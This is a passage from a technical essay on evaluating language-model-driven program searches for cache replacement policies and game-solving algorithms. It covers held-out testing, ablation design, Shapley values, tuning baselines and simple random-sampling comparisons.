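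The eight winning policies varied in how well they did on other traces from the same two collections. The best one beat every existing policy on 64% of the traces in its collection, and the worst did so on 14%. Dwivedula and colleagues conclude that their policies don't overfit to a single trace. That is fair for the better ones, since a policy fitted only to the details of one trace would rarely come first on others. But GDSF, an existing policy, did better on average than any of the eight.

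A specialised policy can lose on other companies' traces and still be useful if it keeps its lead on the next week's requests from the same system. The eight wins can't show whether it will, because the team searched and tested on the same trace.

A follow-up by most of the same team comes closer to a suitable test. In *VULCAN*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) searched on the first million requests of each trace, then tested the winner on the full trace. They did this for 32 combinations of trace, cache size and object size, comparing each winner with nine existing policies. The specialised policy beat all nine in only two cases and finished in the top three in 13. If all ten policies were equally good, each would come first in about three cases and in the top three in about ten, so the specialised policies were fairly consistent but seldom the best.

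This result is much weaker than PolicySmith's eight out of eight, and part of the drop may be due to overfitting to the early requests. But the two studies also used different traces, rival policies and restrictions on the code, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the drop is due to overfitting. The full traces include the first million requests, so scores on the later requests alone could be worse.

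The test was in one respect too strict for the specialised policies. It compared them with whichever of nine existing policies did best on the full trace, but an operator has to choose a policy before seeing the full trace. A fairer baseline is the existing policy that does best on the first million requests. If the specialised policy beats that baseline on the remaining requests, the search was worth running.

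Dwivedula and colleagues also give evidence that this choice matters. They ran 17 existing policies on 106 traces from one collection, and no policy was best on even half of them. But counting wins can exaggerate the benefit of specialising, because the winner may lead by very little. In the PolicySmith study, an operator who always picked the best existing policy for each trace would have gained only about 2% more if the eight new policies were also available.

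### Specialising a processor costs more

A company can change the replacement policy in a software cache at any time, but a processor's replacement logic is partly fixed when the chip is made. Su and colleagues explain that Meta avoids servers designed for a single application because, if demand for that application grows more slowly than expected, other applications can't use the spare servers efficiently. Meta therefore chooses processors by their performance across a range of programs.

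Engineers can adapt a replacement policy to different programs to some extent without building a separate chip for each one. The processor maker that worked with Meta improved its replacement algorithm through microcode, which is low-level control code that a manufacturer can update on finished chips. Chips could also let engineers tune a policy's constants for each program. Both options allow smaller changes than ArchAgent made in Policy62, where it removed Mockingjay's main mechanisms and built something close to SHiP. A chip would need very flexible hardware to switch between two designs that different.

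If a chip can hold only one replacement policy, its designers need to know how that policy performs on everything the chip will run. Gupta and colleagues report Policy62's results only for the Google traces. A company that runs only similar programs may not care how Policy62 performs on SPEC, but a company that sells processors to the public needs to know.

### Matching the test to the claim

A policy that wins on one set of programs and loses on others may be specialised or overfitted, depending on what the team claims. Each claim needs a different test:

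| Claim | Test that it needs |
|---|---|
| Faster on memory-intensive SPEC programs | Similar programs that played no part in the search |
| Faster on data-centre programs | Programs from several companies, on a multi-core machine |
| Faster in general | Several suites and machine settings, with the best earlier design for each suite as the rival |
| Faster for one deployment | Later traces from that deployment, with a rival chosen on the earlier traces |

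Policy62's 5% lead over SHiP could support a claim about Google's programs, but the search and the final test used the same 11 traces. Testing that claim would require new recordings of the same programs, and testing a claim about data centres in general would require other companies' programs, such as Meta's.

The team should also state its claim before it sees the results. Otherwise, if it searches for a general policy and finds one that wins on only one suite out of five, it can report a successful search for a specialised policy. With five suites to choose from, one win may be luck, so the team would need new traces of the same kind as those in the winning suite to support the narrower claim.

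A specialised gain can also shrink as conditions change. Dwivedula and colleagues point out that some changes are obvious, such as new hardware, while others are easy to miss, such as requests that vary with the time of day. Programs change too, and Su and colleagues report that engineers make thousands of changes a day to Facebook's web application. A policy that keeps learning while it runs can adapt to some of these changes, although its fixed thresholds stay the same.

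A single later trace is therefore not enough. The team could search on one week of traces, then measure the lead over the rival a week, a month and six months later. The results would show how long the gain lasts and when to search again, which *VULCAN* leaves open. If a 5% gain falls to 1% within a month, the policy may still be worth having in a software cache, where a new search cost the team between $5 and $15 in model fees. A gain that fades that quickly would be a poor reason to change a chip that will be in use for years.

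## Which mechanism in the program causes the gain?

A team may know where a gain holds without knowing what produces it. Policy31 leads Mockingjay by 0.9%, but that figure is for the whole program, which includes four new mechanisms, some changed constants and any other changes left by 18 days of automated editing. A chip designer has to decide which parts are worth the circuit area, and a researcher who wants to reuse an idea needs to know which one worked.

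A program's gain may come from a different part than the one credited with it. For example, PPO, a widely used algorithm for training AI systems by trial and error, scored higher than an earlier algorithm, TRPO. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of that gain to details that appeared only in the code or that papers mentioned as minor additions.

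This mistake is easy to make with evolved code, because language models tend to name and explain mechanisms as they write them. For example, Policy31's code includes a comment that one mechanism makes frequently used blocks "stickier", but this is a prediction that somebody still has to test.

### Dividing the credit between parts

In an ablation, researchers switch parts of a program off or on to see how much each contributes. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineering researchers, describes the usual designs. Researchers can start from the old program and add the new parts one at a time, crediting each part with the change it makes. Or they can start from the complete program and remove one part at a time, putting each back before removing the next. Both designs need few runs, but both can mislead if the parts affect each other.

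Suppose a program has two new mechanisms, A and B. It gains 0.1% with only A, 0.1% with only B, and 0.9% with both.

- Adding A and then B credits A with 0.1 points and B with 0.8. Adding B first reverses the credits.
- Removing either mechanism loses 0.8 points, so each gets credit for 0.8. The credits add up to 1.6 points, although the whole gain is only 0.9.
- Testing every combination reveals the interaction, which is the part of the joint gain that the separate gains don't explain: 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.7 points.
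- The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages each mechanism's contribution over all possible orders. A contributes 0.1 points if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.45. B's is the same, and the two add up to 0.9.

Two mechanisms can also do the same job, in which case removing only one makes little difference. The table compares the example with such a case.

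| | A and B need each other | A and B do the same job |
|---|---|---|
| Gain with either one alone | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Gain with both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Loss from removing one | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Interaction | +0.7 | −0.7 |

In the right-hand case, a removal test makes both mechanisms look almost useless, but removing them together would eliminate the entire gain. The Shapley values are the same in both cases, so a paper that reports them should also report the interactions.

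For a program with a set *N* of *n* parts, let *v*(*S*) be the gain of the version with only the parts in *S* switched on. The Shapley value of part *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

and the interaction among the parts in a set *T* is

$$m(T) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\, v(S)$$

In *CO-GRAFT*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) applied both formulas to language models trained to answer questions by searching for information. They divided the work into four roles (reasoning, deciding whether to search, writing the query and giving the answer) and tested all 16 ways of assigning these roles to the trained model or its untrained version. In one case, using the trained model only for reasoning raised accuracy by 0.1 points, and using it only for the decision to search lowered accuracy by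 2.5 points. The interaction between the two roles was +8.8 points, so using the trained model for both raised accuracy by 6.4 points, a gain that testing each role alone would have missed.

Chandradevan and colleagues report percentage shares of a gain only when the total is at least four points, about four times their noise floor, because shares of a small gain are unstable. By the same standard, dividing Policy31's 0.9% lead into shares would require a noise floor of about 0.2 points or less.

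### Policy31's four mechanisms

According to Gupta and colleagues, the search added four mechanisms to Mockingjay, which evicts the line with the most distant predicted reuse:

- The Insertion Quality Predictor learns which instructions tend to load data that the program never uses again. It increases the predicted reuse time of such lines, so the policy evicts them sooner.
- Hawks and Doves keeps a two-bit count of how often the program has used each line, and subtracts a bonus for each use from the predicted reuse time.
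- Prefetch-aware retention gives up lines that a prefetcher could easily fetch again and protects those that are hard to prefetch.
- Cache Pressure-Aware Adaptive Throttling (CPAAT) monitors the overall miss rate. When the rate is high, the policy admits new lines more cautiously and protects what is already in the cache.

For example, suppose one line has a predicted reuse time of 10 units and three recorded uses, and another has a predicted reuse time of 8 units and no recorded uses. Mockingjay would evict the first line. With a bonus of one unit per use, Hawks and Doves lowers the first line's value to 7, so Policy31 evicts the second line instead.

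The mechanisms probably interact. The first three all adjust the predicted reuse time. CPAAT helps decide which lines enter the cache, so it may keep out some of the useless lines that the Insertion Quality Predictor would otherwise have marked for early eviction.

### What Policy31's ablation shows

Gupta and colleagues added the mechanisms one at a time until the policy was complete, using billion-instruction runs with prefetching on. Together, CPAAT and Hawks and Doves supplied 0.8%, most of the gain. The Insertion Quality Predictor and prefetch-aware retention added little and helped only in combination with all the other mechanisms.

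This is useful evidence that most of the gain comes with two of the mechanisms, but it doesn't establish how much each one contributes. The team reports only one order, so each mechanism was tested with only one combination of the others. If CPAAT and the Insertion Quality Predictor do overlapping jobs, the results would understate the contribution of whichever was added later. A single order also can't show whether a weak mechanism needs all of the others or just one of them.

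The ablation used the same 19 workloads as the search, so it can't show whether a mechanism helps in general or only on those workloads. The team also reports no confidence intervals. The 95% interval for a contribution of 0.1 points would exclude zero only if the contribution's standard deviation across the 19 workloads were below about 0.2 points.

An ablation with prefetching off would be a partly independent check. Policy31 still beats Mockingjay by 0.7% in that configuration, where prefetch-aware retention should have no effect, so that gain must come from the other three mechanisms or from other edits.

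Policy31 may differ from Mockingjay in more than the four mechanisms, since the search could change or delete any of Mockingjay's code. With all four switched off, Policy31 should run at Mockingjay's speed on every workload. If it doesn't, some of the difference in speed comes from other edits.

Where a part has a simpler alternative, a designer might also try that instead, as the statistics guide recommends. For Hawks and Doves, one bit per line could record whether the program has used the line at all. This would take 4 KB instead of 8 KB. If the policy ran just as fast, the longer count would be unnecessary.

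### What would a full test cost?

Four mechanisms, each on or off, give 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Running them all on 19 workloads takes 304 simulations, some of which last more than 12 hours. At 12 hours each, they would take 3,648 hours in total, and a cluster could run them in parallel. By comparison, a search that scores 1,000 candidates on 19 workloads, at up to an hour per run, can use 19,000 hours. Adding the mechanisms in one order already covers five combinations, so the ArchAgent team would need to run only the other 11, which takes 209 simulations.

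The number of combinations doubles with each additional mechanism. Testing every combination of ten mechanisms would take 1,024 versions of the policy and 19,456 simulations. Researchers can reduce this number by testing a carefully chosen subset of the combinations. Lecture slides by Lilja (2004) describe how Yi, Lilja and Hawkins did this to find which of a processor simulator's many parameters most affected running time. They gave each parameter a high and a low value and changed many parameters at once.

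These savings rely on the assumption that interactions between parts are small enough to ignore, which may not be true of evolved programs. Minitab's *What is a Plackett-Burman design?* explains that designs of this kind mix up the effect of each part with the interactions between pairs of other parts, and recommends them only if those interactions are negligible.

The example with A and B shows how this goes wrong. Add a third mechanism, C, that does nothing, and test four of the eight combinations:

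| A | B | C | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | on | 0.0 |
| on | off | off | 0.1 |
| off | on | off | 0.1 |
| on | on | on | 0.9 |

The average gain is 0.45 with C on and 0.10 with C off, so C appears to add 0.35 points, but this difference is actually half of the interaction between A and B. The researchers can remove the error here by also running the four combinations with every switch reversed, but they will then have tested all eight combinations. With ten mechanisms, a 12-version design and its reverse would take 24 versions instead of 1,024. This would keep interactions between pairs out of the estimates for single mechanisms, although it couldn't identify most of those interactions.

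### Constants that suit only the complete program

Testing every combination still leaves a bias in favour of the complete program. The search chose the program's constants with all the mechanisms on. When researchers switch one off, the remaining constants may no longer suit the program. Some of the slowdown then comes from the poorly suited constants, so the mechanism looks more necessary than it is.

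In Policy31, for example, the usage bonus lowers some lines' predicted reuse times, while the Insertion Quality Predictor raises others. The search may have settled on a large penalty for useless lines because the penalty had to outweigh the bonus. Without the bonus, that penalty could be too large.

Suppose a complete program gains 0.9%, and removing one mechanism cuts the gain to 0.3%. The mechanism appears to contribute 0.6 percentage points. But if retuning the constants raises the reduced program's gain to 0.7%, and further tuning doesn't improve the complete program, the mechanism contributes only 0.2 points.

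Errors of this size are possible in Policy31, since tuning its 13 constants for each workload added 1.5%. When researchers add mechanisms one at a time, this bias understates the gains of the early versions and overstates the gain from the last step. It could explain why two of Policy31's mechanisms seemed to help only when all the others were on.

Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a guide to training machine-learning models, covers the same problem. To find out whether a network benefits from more layers, researchers have to tune the learning rate separately for each number of layers, because the best rate usually depends on that number. If they use one rate throughout, their conclusion may hold only for that rate.

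The remedy is to retune every version, including the complete one, with the same number of trials on the same workloads. The final comparison should use other workloads, because the best result from many trials is partly luck. Google warns that tuning too many constants with too few trials may leave some versions poorly tuned, which can lead to the wrong conclusion. One sign of poor tuning is a best value at the edge of the range the researchers tried.

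Retuning all 16 versions on 19 workloads, with 50 trials for each version on each workload, would take 15,200 short runs of up to an hour each. Retuning only the complete program and the four versions with one mechanism removed would take 4,750.

The search's own records also offer a clue, and checking them takes less compute. The version from just before the search added a mechanism may be a fairer comparison than the final program with that mechanism switched off, because the search selected the earlier version's constants without the mechanism. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) describes a search that, after each evaluation, breaks the parent and child programs into functions and constants and records the results by component. This made the search faster and led to better programs. However, each record describes one edit to one program, so it has the same weakness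 as adding parts in a single order.

### An ablation on games the search never saw

A study of game-solving algorithms shows how much an ablation can depend on the test cases. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a method for games with hidden information, such as poker. CFR plays a game against itself many times and keeps a running total of regret for each possible action, which is how much better the player would have done by choosing that action. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regret. Its final strategy is an average of the strategies it used along the way.

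The score was exploitability, the average amount a player could gain by switching to the best possible reply while the others kept their strategies. Lower is better, and a perfect equilibrium scores zero. Li and colleagues calculated exploitability exactly by going through every branch of each game, and their algorithms used no random numbers, so the scores contain no measurement error.

The search started from CFR+, an established variant, and used four small games, one each of Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Goofspiel and Liar's Dice. The team kept 14 other games for testing. Each run lasted 1,000 iterations. The search produced VAD-CFR, which had lower exploitability than every human-designed rival on 15 of the 18 games.

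Li and colleagues tested five of its mechanisms:

- The warm start leaves the first 500 iterations out of the average strategy.
- Asymmetric discounting makes the algorithm forget negative regret much faster than positive regret.
- Prediction gives extra weight to the latest regret and raises the totals to the power 1.5, which favours the best actions more strongly.
- Volatility tracking adjusts the discounting according to the size of recent regrets.
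- The boost multiplies new positive regrets by 1.1.

At its basic settings, the discounting multiplies the accumulated regret at iteration *t* by

$$d_t = \frac{t^{p}}{t^{p}+1}$$

where *p* is 1.5 for positive regret and −0.1 for negative regret. At iteration 100, the algorithm keeps 99.9% of an action's positive regret but only 39% of its negative regret. An action that did badly early on can therefore return to use within a few iterations.

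To measure each mechanism, the team switched it off and compared the final exploitability on each game *g*:

$$s_g = \log_{10}\bigl(\mathrm{Expl}_{\text{full}}\bigr) - \log_{10}\bigl(\mathrm{Expl}_{\text{reduced}}\bigr)$$

A negative score means the change made the algorithm worse, and a score of −1 means exploitability became ten times as high. The team averaged the scores after dropping the highest and lowest quarters. The last row of the table is WOP-CFR, a simplified algorithm that keeps only the warm start, asymmetric discounting and prediction.

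| Version | Score on the 4 training games | Score on the 14 test games | Test exploitability relative to VAD-CFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without volatility tracking | −0.842 | −0.029 | 1.07 times |
| Without the boost | −0.954 | −0.204 | 1.6 times |
| Without prediction | −7.029 | −0.905 | 8 times |
| Without asymmetric discounting | −4.192 | −1.065 | 12 times |
| Without the warm start | −5.256 | −2.003 | 100 times |
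| WOP-CFR | −0.802 | +0.119 | 0.76 times |

An ablation on the training games alone would have been misleading. Removing volatility tracking made exploitability about seven times higher on the training games but only 7% higher on the test games. The most important mechanism also changed, from prediction on the training games to the warm start on the test games. However, the training figures are fragile because they use only the middle two of four game scores.

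WOP-CFR's exploitability was about six times VAD-CFR's on the training games but 24% lower on the test games. So the parts that WOP-CFR drops had fitted VAD-CFR to the training games. Policy31's ablation could not have revealed this kind of overfitting, because it used only the search workloads.

### Why did the simpler algorithm do better?

Testing one removal at a time would not have led to WOP-CFR. Removing volatility tracking alone lowered the test score by 0.029, and removing the boost alone lowered it by 0.204. If the two effects added up, removing both would lower the score by 0.233. WOP-CFR has neither mechanism, and its score was 0.119 higher than the original program's, or 0.352 better than the sum of the two effects predicts.

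Li and colleagues explain this as tight coupling, in which removing one mechanism upsets the others that depend on it. That is plausible, but the published code suggests another explanation. WOP-CFR also lacks a limit on negative regret and three adjustments to the weights in the average strategy, and none of these four parts was ablated separately. Two of the adjustments partly cancel out, because one gives less weight to iterations with large regrets and the other gives more. Removing any one of the four parts could have harmed the test score by itself.

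A version with only volatility tracking and the boost switched off would show how much of the 0.352 comes from their interaction. The sum is also only a rough guide, because the middle half of the scores can come from different games for each version.

The loss from removing the boost may be partly a tuning problem. Li and colleagues describe the ablations as changes of setting and mention no retuning, and WOP-CFR keeps the constants that evolved in VAD-CFR. WOP-CFR might do better on the training games with constants of its own. The prediction test also changed both the extra weight on recent regret and the power of 1.5, so it can't show which of them mattered.

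The warm start lasts 500 iterations, which may suit the test's run length of 1,000. In a run of 400 iterations, the algorithm would never start averaging. The hundredfold effect has therefore been shown only for runs of 1,000 iterations. Repeating the ablation at several run lengths, with the warm start set to a fixed fraction of each run, would show whether the idea works more generally.

### Did the test games guide the simplification?

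The search did not use the 14 test games, but Li and colleagues dropped volatility tracking and the boost partly because removing them had little effect on the test score. The +0.119 is therefore not a fully held-out result for WOP-CFR.

The resulting bias is probably small, because there were few mechanisms to choose between and the same two would have ranked as least important on the training scores alone. Removing either of those two worsened the training score by less than one unit, while removing any of the other three worsened it by more than four. However, the decision to simplify did rely on the test games, because every removal worsened the training score.

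The test games also resemble the training games. Eleven of the 14 belong to the same three families (poker, Goofspiel and Liar's Dice), and the other three are versions of Colonel Blotto and Battleship. Since the average leaves out the highest and lowest quarters, those three games might not count towards it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their result mainly concerns games from the same families. They also ran only one search, so another run might have produced different mechanisms.

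The team also tested a second algorithm, PSRO, which gives each player a growing pool of strategies and repeatedly adds the best reply against a mixture of the opponents' strategies. The search evolved two rules for choosing mixtures, one for building the pools and one for the final evaluation. Using the pool-building rule for both cut exploitability by about 40% on the training games, so the search had missed a simplification that would have improved its score.

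Based on the ablation, Li and colleagues then wrote PM-PSRO, a simpler version that uses a single rule for both jobs. Its exploitability on the test games was about 13% lower than the evolved version's. They also tried both versions on randomly generated games, 1,000 for each combination of players and actions, and both beat all the established methods. This supports PM-PSRO as a good algorithm but doesn't confirm that it beats the evolved version. WOP-CFR still lacks a clean test, which a similar set of random games with hidden information would provide.

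### How often does testing one part at a time fail?

Identifying which mechanism causes the gain requires results for every combination of mechanisms. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) reports results for all 32 combinations of five common parts of a language-model agent: tool use, structured reasoning, reflection on its own work, memory and planning. Liu tested them with a small Llama model on 100 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining several facts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent scored 0.284 with tool use alone and 0.210 with all five parts.

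The table is calculated from Liu's full results. Each part can join 16 different combinations of the other four.

| Part | Combinations (of 16) in which adding it raised the score | Change when added to tool use alone | Change when removed from the full agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 16 | – | −0.183 |
| Structured reasoning | 11 | −0.067 | −0.068 |
| Reflection | 10 | −0.072 | 0.000 |
| Memory | 3 | −0.104 | +0.044 |
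| Planning | 1 | −0.080 | +0.003 |

Adding structured reasoning to tool use lowered the score by 0.067, but removing it from the full agent also lowered the score, by 0.068. Both results can be correct because the other parts differed between the two tests, so neither result measures the general effect of structured reasoning.

Many of the smaller effects could be noise. Over ten repeated runs, the score for tool use alone had a standard deviation of 0.039. Liu also checked whether a part helped a larger combination more than a smaller one contained in it, and found that it did in 183 of 325 cases (56%). If the parts' effects just added up, noise alone would put the share at about half, and Liu accepts that 56% can't be distinguished from chance.

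Liu also found that adding up the parts' separate effects explains 91.6% of the variation between combinations, and concludes that developers can assess the parts independently. That conclusion is too strong, because tool use alone explains about 86% of the variation, partly because it includes the instructions for submitting an answer. The other four parts' separate effects explain only about 40% of the remainder, and the rest is a mixture of interactions and noise. The study is therefore little evidence that parts can be assessed independently in programs like Policy31, where every contribution is small.

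Step-by-step selection did better than single tests. Researchers add the part that helps most, test the remaining parts again, and stop when nothing helps. Liu reports that this method failed on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, because it stopped at tool use alone, with 22% accuracy, when the best combination reached 43%. But Liu's results show that adding reflection to tool use raised accuracy to 33%, so the method would have continued. Adding structured reasoning next would have reached the best combination.

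On HotpotQA, adding parts step by step also finds the best combination, which scores 0.284. Removing them step by step from the full agent ends at 0.271, but the difference is within the noise of repeated runs. With a larger Llama model, both adding and removing reach the best score of 0.441. Step-by-step testing works better than a single round of tests because it measures each part again after every change.

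Step-by-step removal would save little for Policy31, which has only 16 combinations of mechanisms. With ten mechanisms, it requires testing at most 56 versions instead of 1,024, which leaves more computing time to retune each one. It doesn't divide the credit fairly, and it can keep two mechanisms when removing both would improve the policy but removing either one alone wouldn't. But it can produce a smaller policy that keeps the gain, which may be all a chip designer needs.

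## Would a simpler search have found the same gain?

A paper about a code search usually claims both that the new program is faster than the old one and that the search method is responsible for the gain. The second claim can be false even if the first is true. A chip designer who only wants a faster cache policy can ignore the second claim, but it matters to anyone deciding whether to build or buy a code search system.

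Several other things can earn the credit:

- The seed program may already supply most of the performance, as Mockingjay does for Policy31.
- The prompt may contain hints from experts who know what works.
- People decide what the search may change, and a better formulation of the problem can raise the best possible score.
- An ordinary optimiser might get the same gain by tuning the seed program's constants.
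- With enough tries, a language model might write an equally good program without ever seeing an earlier attempt.

### Random sampling for 20 dollars

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine mathematical problems that Novikov and colleagues had used to test AlphaEvolve. One problem is to fit 26 circles in a unit square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible.

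The first simple method, random sampling, gives a language model the same prompt up to 2,000 times and keeps the best program. The second, sequential conditioned sampling, generates 20 programs, then adds three of those that ran successfully to the prompt for the next 20. It picks the three at random, not by score, and starts over after ten rounds.

Each method had $20 per problem for model fees. All three methods tied on two of the nine problems. On the other seven, ShinkaEvolve won five and lost two against random sampling, and won three and lost four against the sequential method. The simple methods were competitive but not clearly better. Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so luck could have changed several of these results.

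Beating ShinkaEvolve also doesn't always mean the result is good. The goal in one problem is to fit as many equal spheres as possible around a central one in 11 dimensions, with each touching it. Both simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402, but the record before AlphaEvolve was 592. AlphaEvolve reached 593, probably with a much larger budget and more expert knowledge, so its search method may not explain the higher score.

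The team is unlikely to have run ShinkaEvolve badly. Gideoni did part of the work as an intern at Sakana AI, which developed ShinkaEvolve, and one of its developers helped with the runs.

Results in other areas were mixed. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten optimisation problems from programming contests, with 50 programs per method. The sequential method matched or beat AIDE, a specialised system, in six of ten machine-learning competitions, but random sampling did so in only two. Seeing earlier programs seems to have helped in those competitions.

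### Hints and the choice of problem

ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circle problem includes expert advice, such as which optimisation routines to use and where to put the larger circles. ShinkaEvolve found its best known packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a plain description of the task. If the advice made no difference, four successes in six runs would still be split this way about one time in five. This is weak evidence that the advice helped, but it shows how a difference in prompts could look like a difference between search methods.

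Giving every method the same hints doesn't fully solve the problem. With ShinkaEvolve's prompt, random sampling's best total fell from 2.632 to 2.626, and the sequential method's fell from 2.636 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the developers wrote the hints to prevent ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes. Random sampling did reach ShinkaEvolve's best packing when the prompt included a function that computes the radii exactly. A fair comparison should therefore use a neutral prompt or allow equal effort to improve each method's prompt.

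The formulation of a problem can matter more than the prompt or the search. In one of the nine problems, the program chooses the coefficients of a polynomial to lower a bound. With the usual formulation, every method lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed more coefficients and rescaled the polynomials to reduce numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, every method then reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large.

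In cache design, the formulation includes the storage limit, the information the simulator passes to the policy, and the parts of the processor the search may edit. If a team relaxes any of these for the search, it should also relax it for the older design.

### A lead that vanished on re-scoring

Gideoni and colleagues also searched for agent scaffolds, which are programs that answer a question through several calls to a language model. They scored scaffolds by accuracy on 30 competition mathematics questions, with three attempts at each. By this score, random sampling appeared to find a better scaffold than ShinkaEvolve did.

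When the team scored the scaffolds ten times instead of three, the lead disappeared. ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 0.49 probability of beating random sampling's in a single run. On the next year's questions, both scaffolds did worse than a simple hand-written one that asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer.

The team then re-scored the most promising scaffolds from random sampling with more repetitions before choosing a winner. The scaffold chosen this way did about as well as a majority vote of ten answers. This improvement came from a more accurate evaluator, with no change to how the model generated programs.

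### How much can an ordinary tuner do?

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four search systems and found that tuning numerical constants was the most common type of edit. They then measured how much of a search's gain an ordinary tuner could produce.

They divide a program into a structure *s* and its constants $\theta$. The tuning ceiling is the best score that the structure can reach with any constants. The tuning gap is the search's final best score, $f_{\text{evo}}$, minus that ceiling:

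$$\Delta(s) = f_{\text{evo}} - \max_{\theta} f(s(\theta))$$

If the gap is zero or negative, tuning that one program would have done at least as well as continuing the search.

Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of runs. A language model picked out the constants worth tuning, typically six per program. Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that uses past results to choose the next settings, then tried 24 settings. It improved 22 of the programs, left eight unchanged and made six worse. (A tuner that also kept the original settings would never make a program worse.)

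For 15 of the programs, the team compared the tuned score with the final score of the run that produced the program. Tuning matched or beat the final score in 13 cases. One run worked on the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points placed so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. The search ended at 0.521 after 100 rounds, while tuning an earlier program from the same run reached 0.886.

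The search still deserves credit for the structure of those programs, which its earlier rounds wrote. But on these mathematical problems, its later rounds were often an inefficient way to tune constants. The test doesn't show how much a tuner could have improved the original seed program, and we would need that comparison to credit the search as a whole.

Pelleriti and colleagues also tested whether a search's gains were repeatable. They took 36 cases where a search had found a new best program and, for each one, gave a language model the original prompt ten more times. The new programs usually ran but were almost never identical to the original. They typically reached 76% of the original's score, and the team concluded that the gains are broadly reproducible.

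The 76% doesn't support that conclusion, because it is a share of the whole score, not of the gain. If the parent program already had 76% of the new score, the repeats added nothing. In one case the repeats reached 96% of the breakthrough's score, but the team classes that case as a return to the parent program. Dividing each repeat's gain over the parent by the original gain would give a clearer answer.

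Search scores were also a poor guide to which system worked best. Pelleriti and colleagues re-scored 30 runs on the private tests of programming contests and found that the private score rose in nine runs, fell in nine and stayed the same in 12. On one problem, OpenEvolve's private result improved by 1,606 rating points, while ShinkaEvolve's fell by 1,610 even though its public score had risen. A fair comparison of search methods therefore needs held-out tests, just as a comparison of programs does.

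### The tuned Mockingjay that nobody reported

In ArchAgent, tuning added more speed than the new logic did. Policy31 was 0.9% faster than Mockingjay, and Policy31-Tuned was 1.5% faster than Policy31. The tuned constants include the bonuses and penalties the policy applies to cache lines, and the thresholds that trigger its mechanisms.

But the two gains aren't directly comparable. Policy31 has to use one set of constants for all 19 workloads, while the tuned version can use 19 sets. The tuning also used the final test's own runs, unlike the search for Policy31. And Mockingjay had no tuning of either kind, as the table of gains over LRU shows:

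| Policy | Published constants | One set tuned for all 19 workloads | A separate set for each workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mockingjay | 7.0% | not reported | not reported |
| Policy31 | – | 8.0% | about 9.6% |

Policy31's 8.0% gain belongs in the middle column because the search also chose its constants. The fair comparison is with Mockingjay using one set of constants tuned on the same workloads. If tuning raised Mockingjay's gain from 7.0% to 7.8%, only 0.2 points of Policy31's 1.0-point lead could come from its new logic. If tuning raised Mockingjay's gain only to 7.1%, the new logic could account for 0.9 points. For Policy31-Tuned, the fair comparison is with Mockingjay tuned separately for each workload.

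A first test could try 24 settings on 19 workloads. That takes 456 short simulations, compared with 19,000 for a search that scores 1,000 candidates on the same workloads. For a strict comparison, the tuner should get as many simulations as the search.

Gupta and colleagues compare their search with human effort rather than with a simpler search. They conclude that ArchAgent achieved its gains three to five times faster than people, based on development times estimated by the designers of earlier policies. A tuner might have been faster still, so this doesn't show that an evolutionary search was necessary. ArchAgent also started from the policy those people had already designed.

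### Seeds, prompts and models in Agentic Architect

In the April version of their paper, Kypriotis and colleagues tested two seed programs for cache replacement, Mockingjay and SHiP. OpenEvolve improved Mockingjay from 1.056 to 1.062 times the speed of LRU, but SHiP only from 1.049 to 1.050. Even before the search, Mockingjay was faster than SHiP was after 100 rounds. The team concludes that a search can refine a seed but can't make up for a weak one.

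The paper's own results don't consistently show that a better starting policy leads to a better final one. With AdaEvolve, the best search from SHiP reached 1.053, while a search from Mockingjay reached 1.048. ArchAgent's Policy62 is a stronger counterexample. It was evolved from Mockingjay, which was slower than LRU on Google's traces, yet it beat every earlier design on those traces.

The prompt may explain part of that recovery. ArchAgent's prompts described earlier policies, including SHiP, which Policy62 closely resembles. The model may have started from the prompt's material instead of the seed. Removing SHiP from the prompt would only partly test this, because SHiP is probably in the model's training data too.

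Kypriotis and colleagues also compared four language models, with the same seed, prompt, traces and number of rounds. They appear to have run each model once:

| Model | Speed relative to LRU | Model fees |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.062 | $65 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.057 | $4 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 1.052 | $16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.052 | $21 |
| No search (Mockingjay) | 1.056 | – |

Two of the four searches produced a policy slower than the seed. The average of the four results is 1.056, the same as Mockingjay's speed. The reported gain of 0.6% is therefore the best of several outcomes, and someone who repeats the search once shouldn't expect to match it.

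One run per model isn't enough to rank the models, because repeated runs with the same model might differ by as much as these runs did. The models also had equal rounds but not equal costs. For the price of the Opus run, the team could have run Kimi 16 times. If Kimi's results varied with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best of 16 runs would be about 0.5 points above its average, which could be enough to match Opus. But those runs would need 16 times as much simulation, so the better choice depends on whether model fees or simulations cost more.

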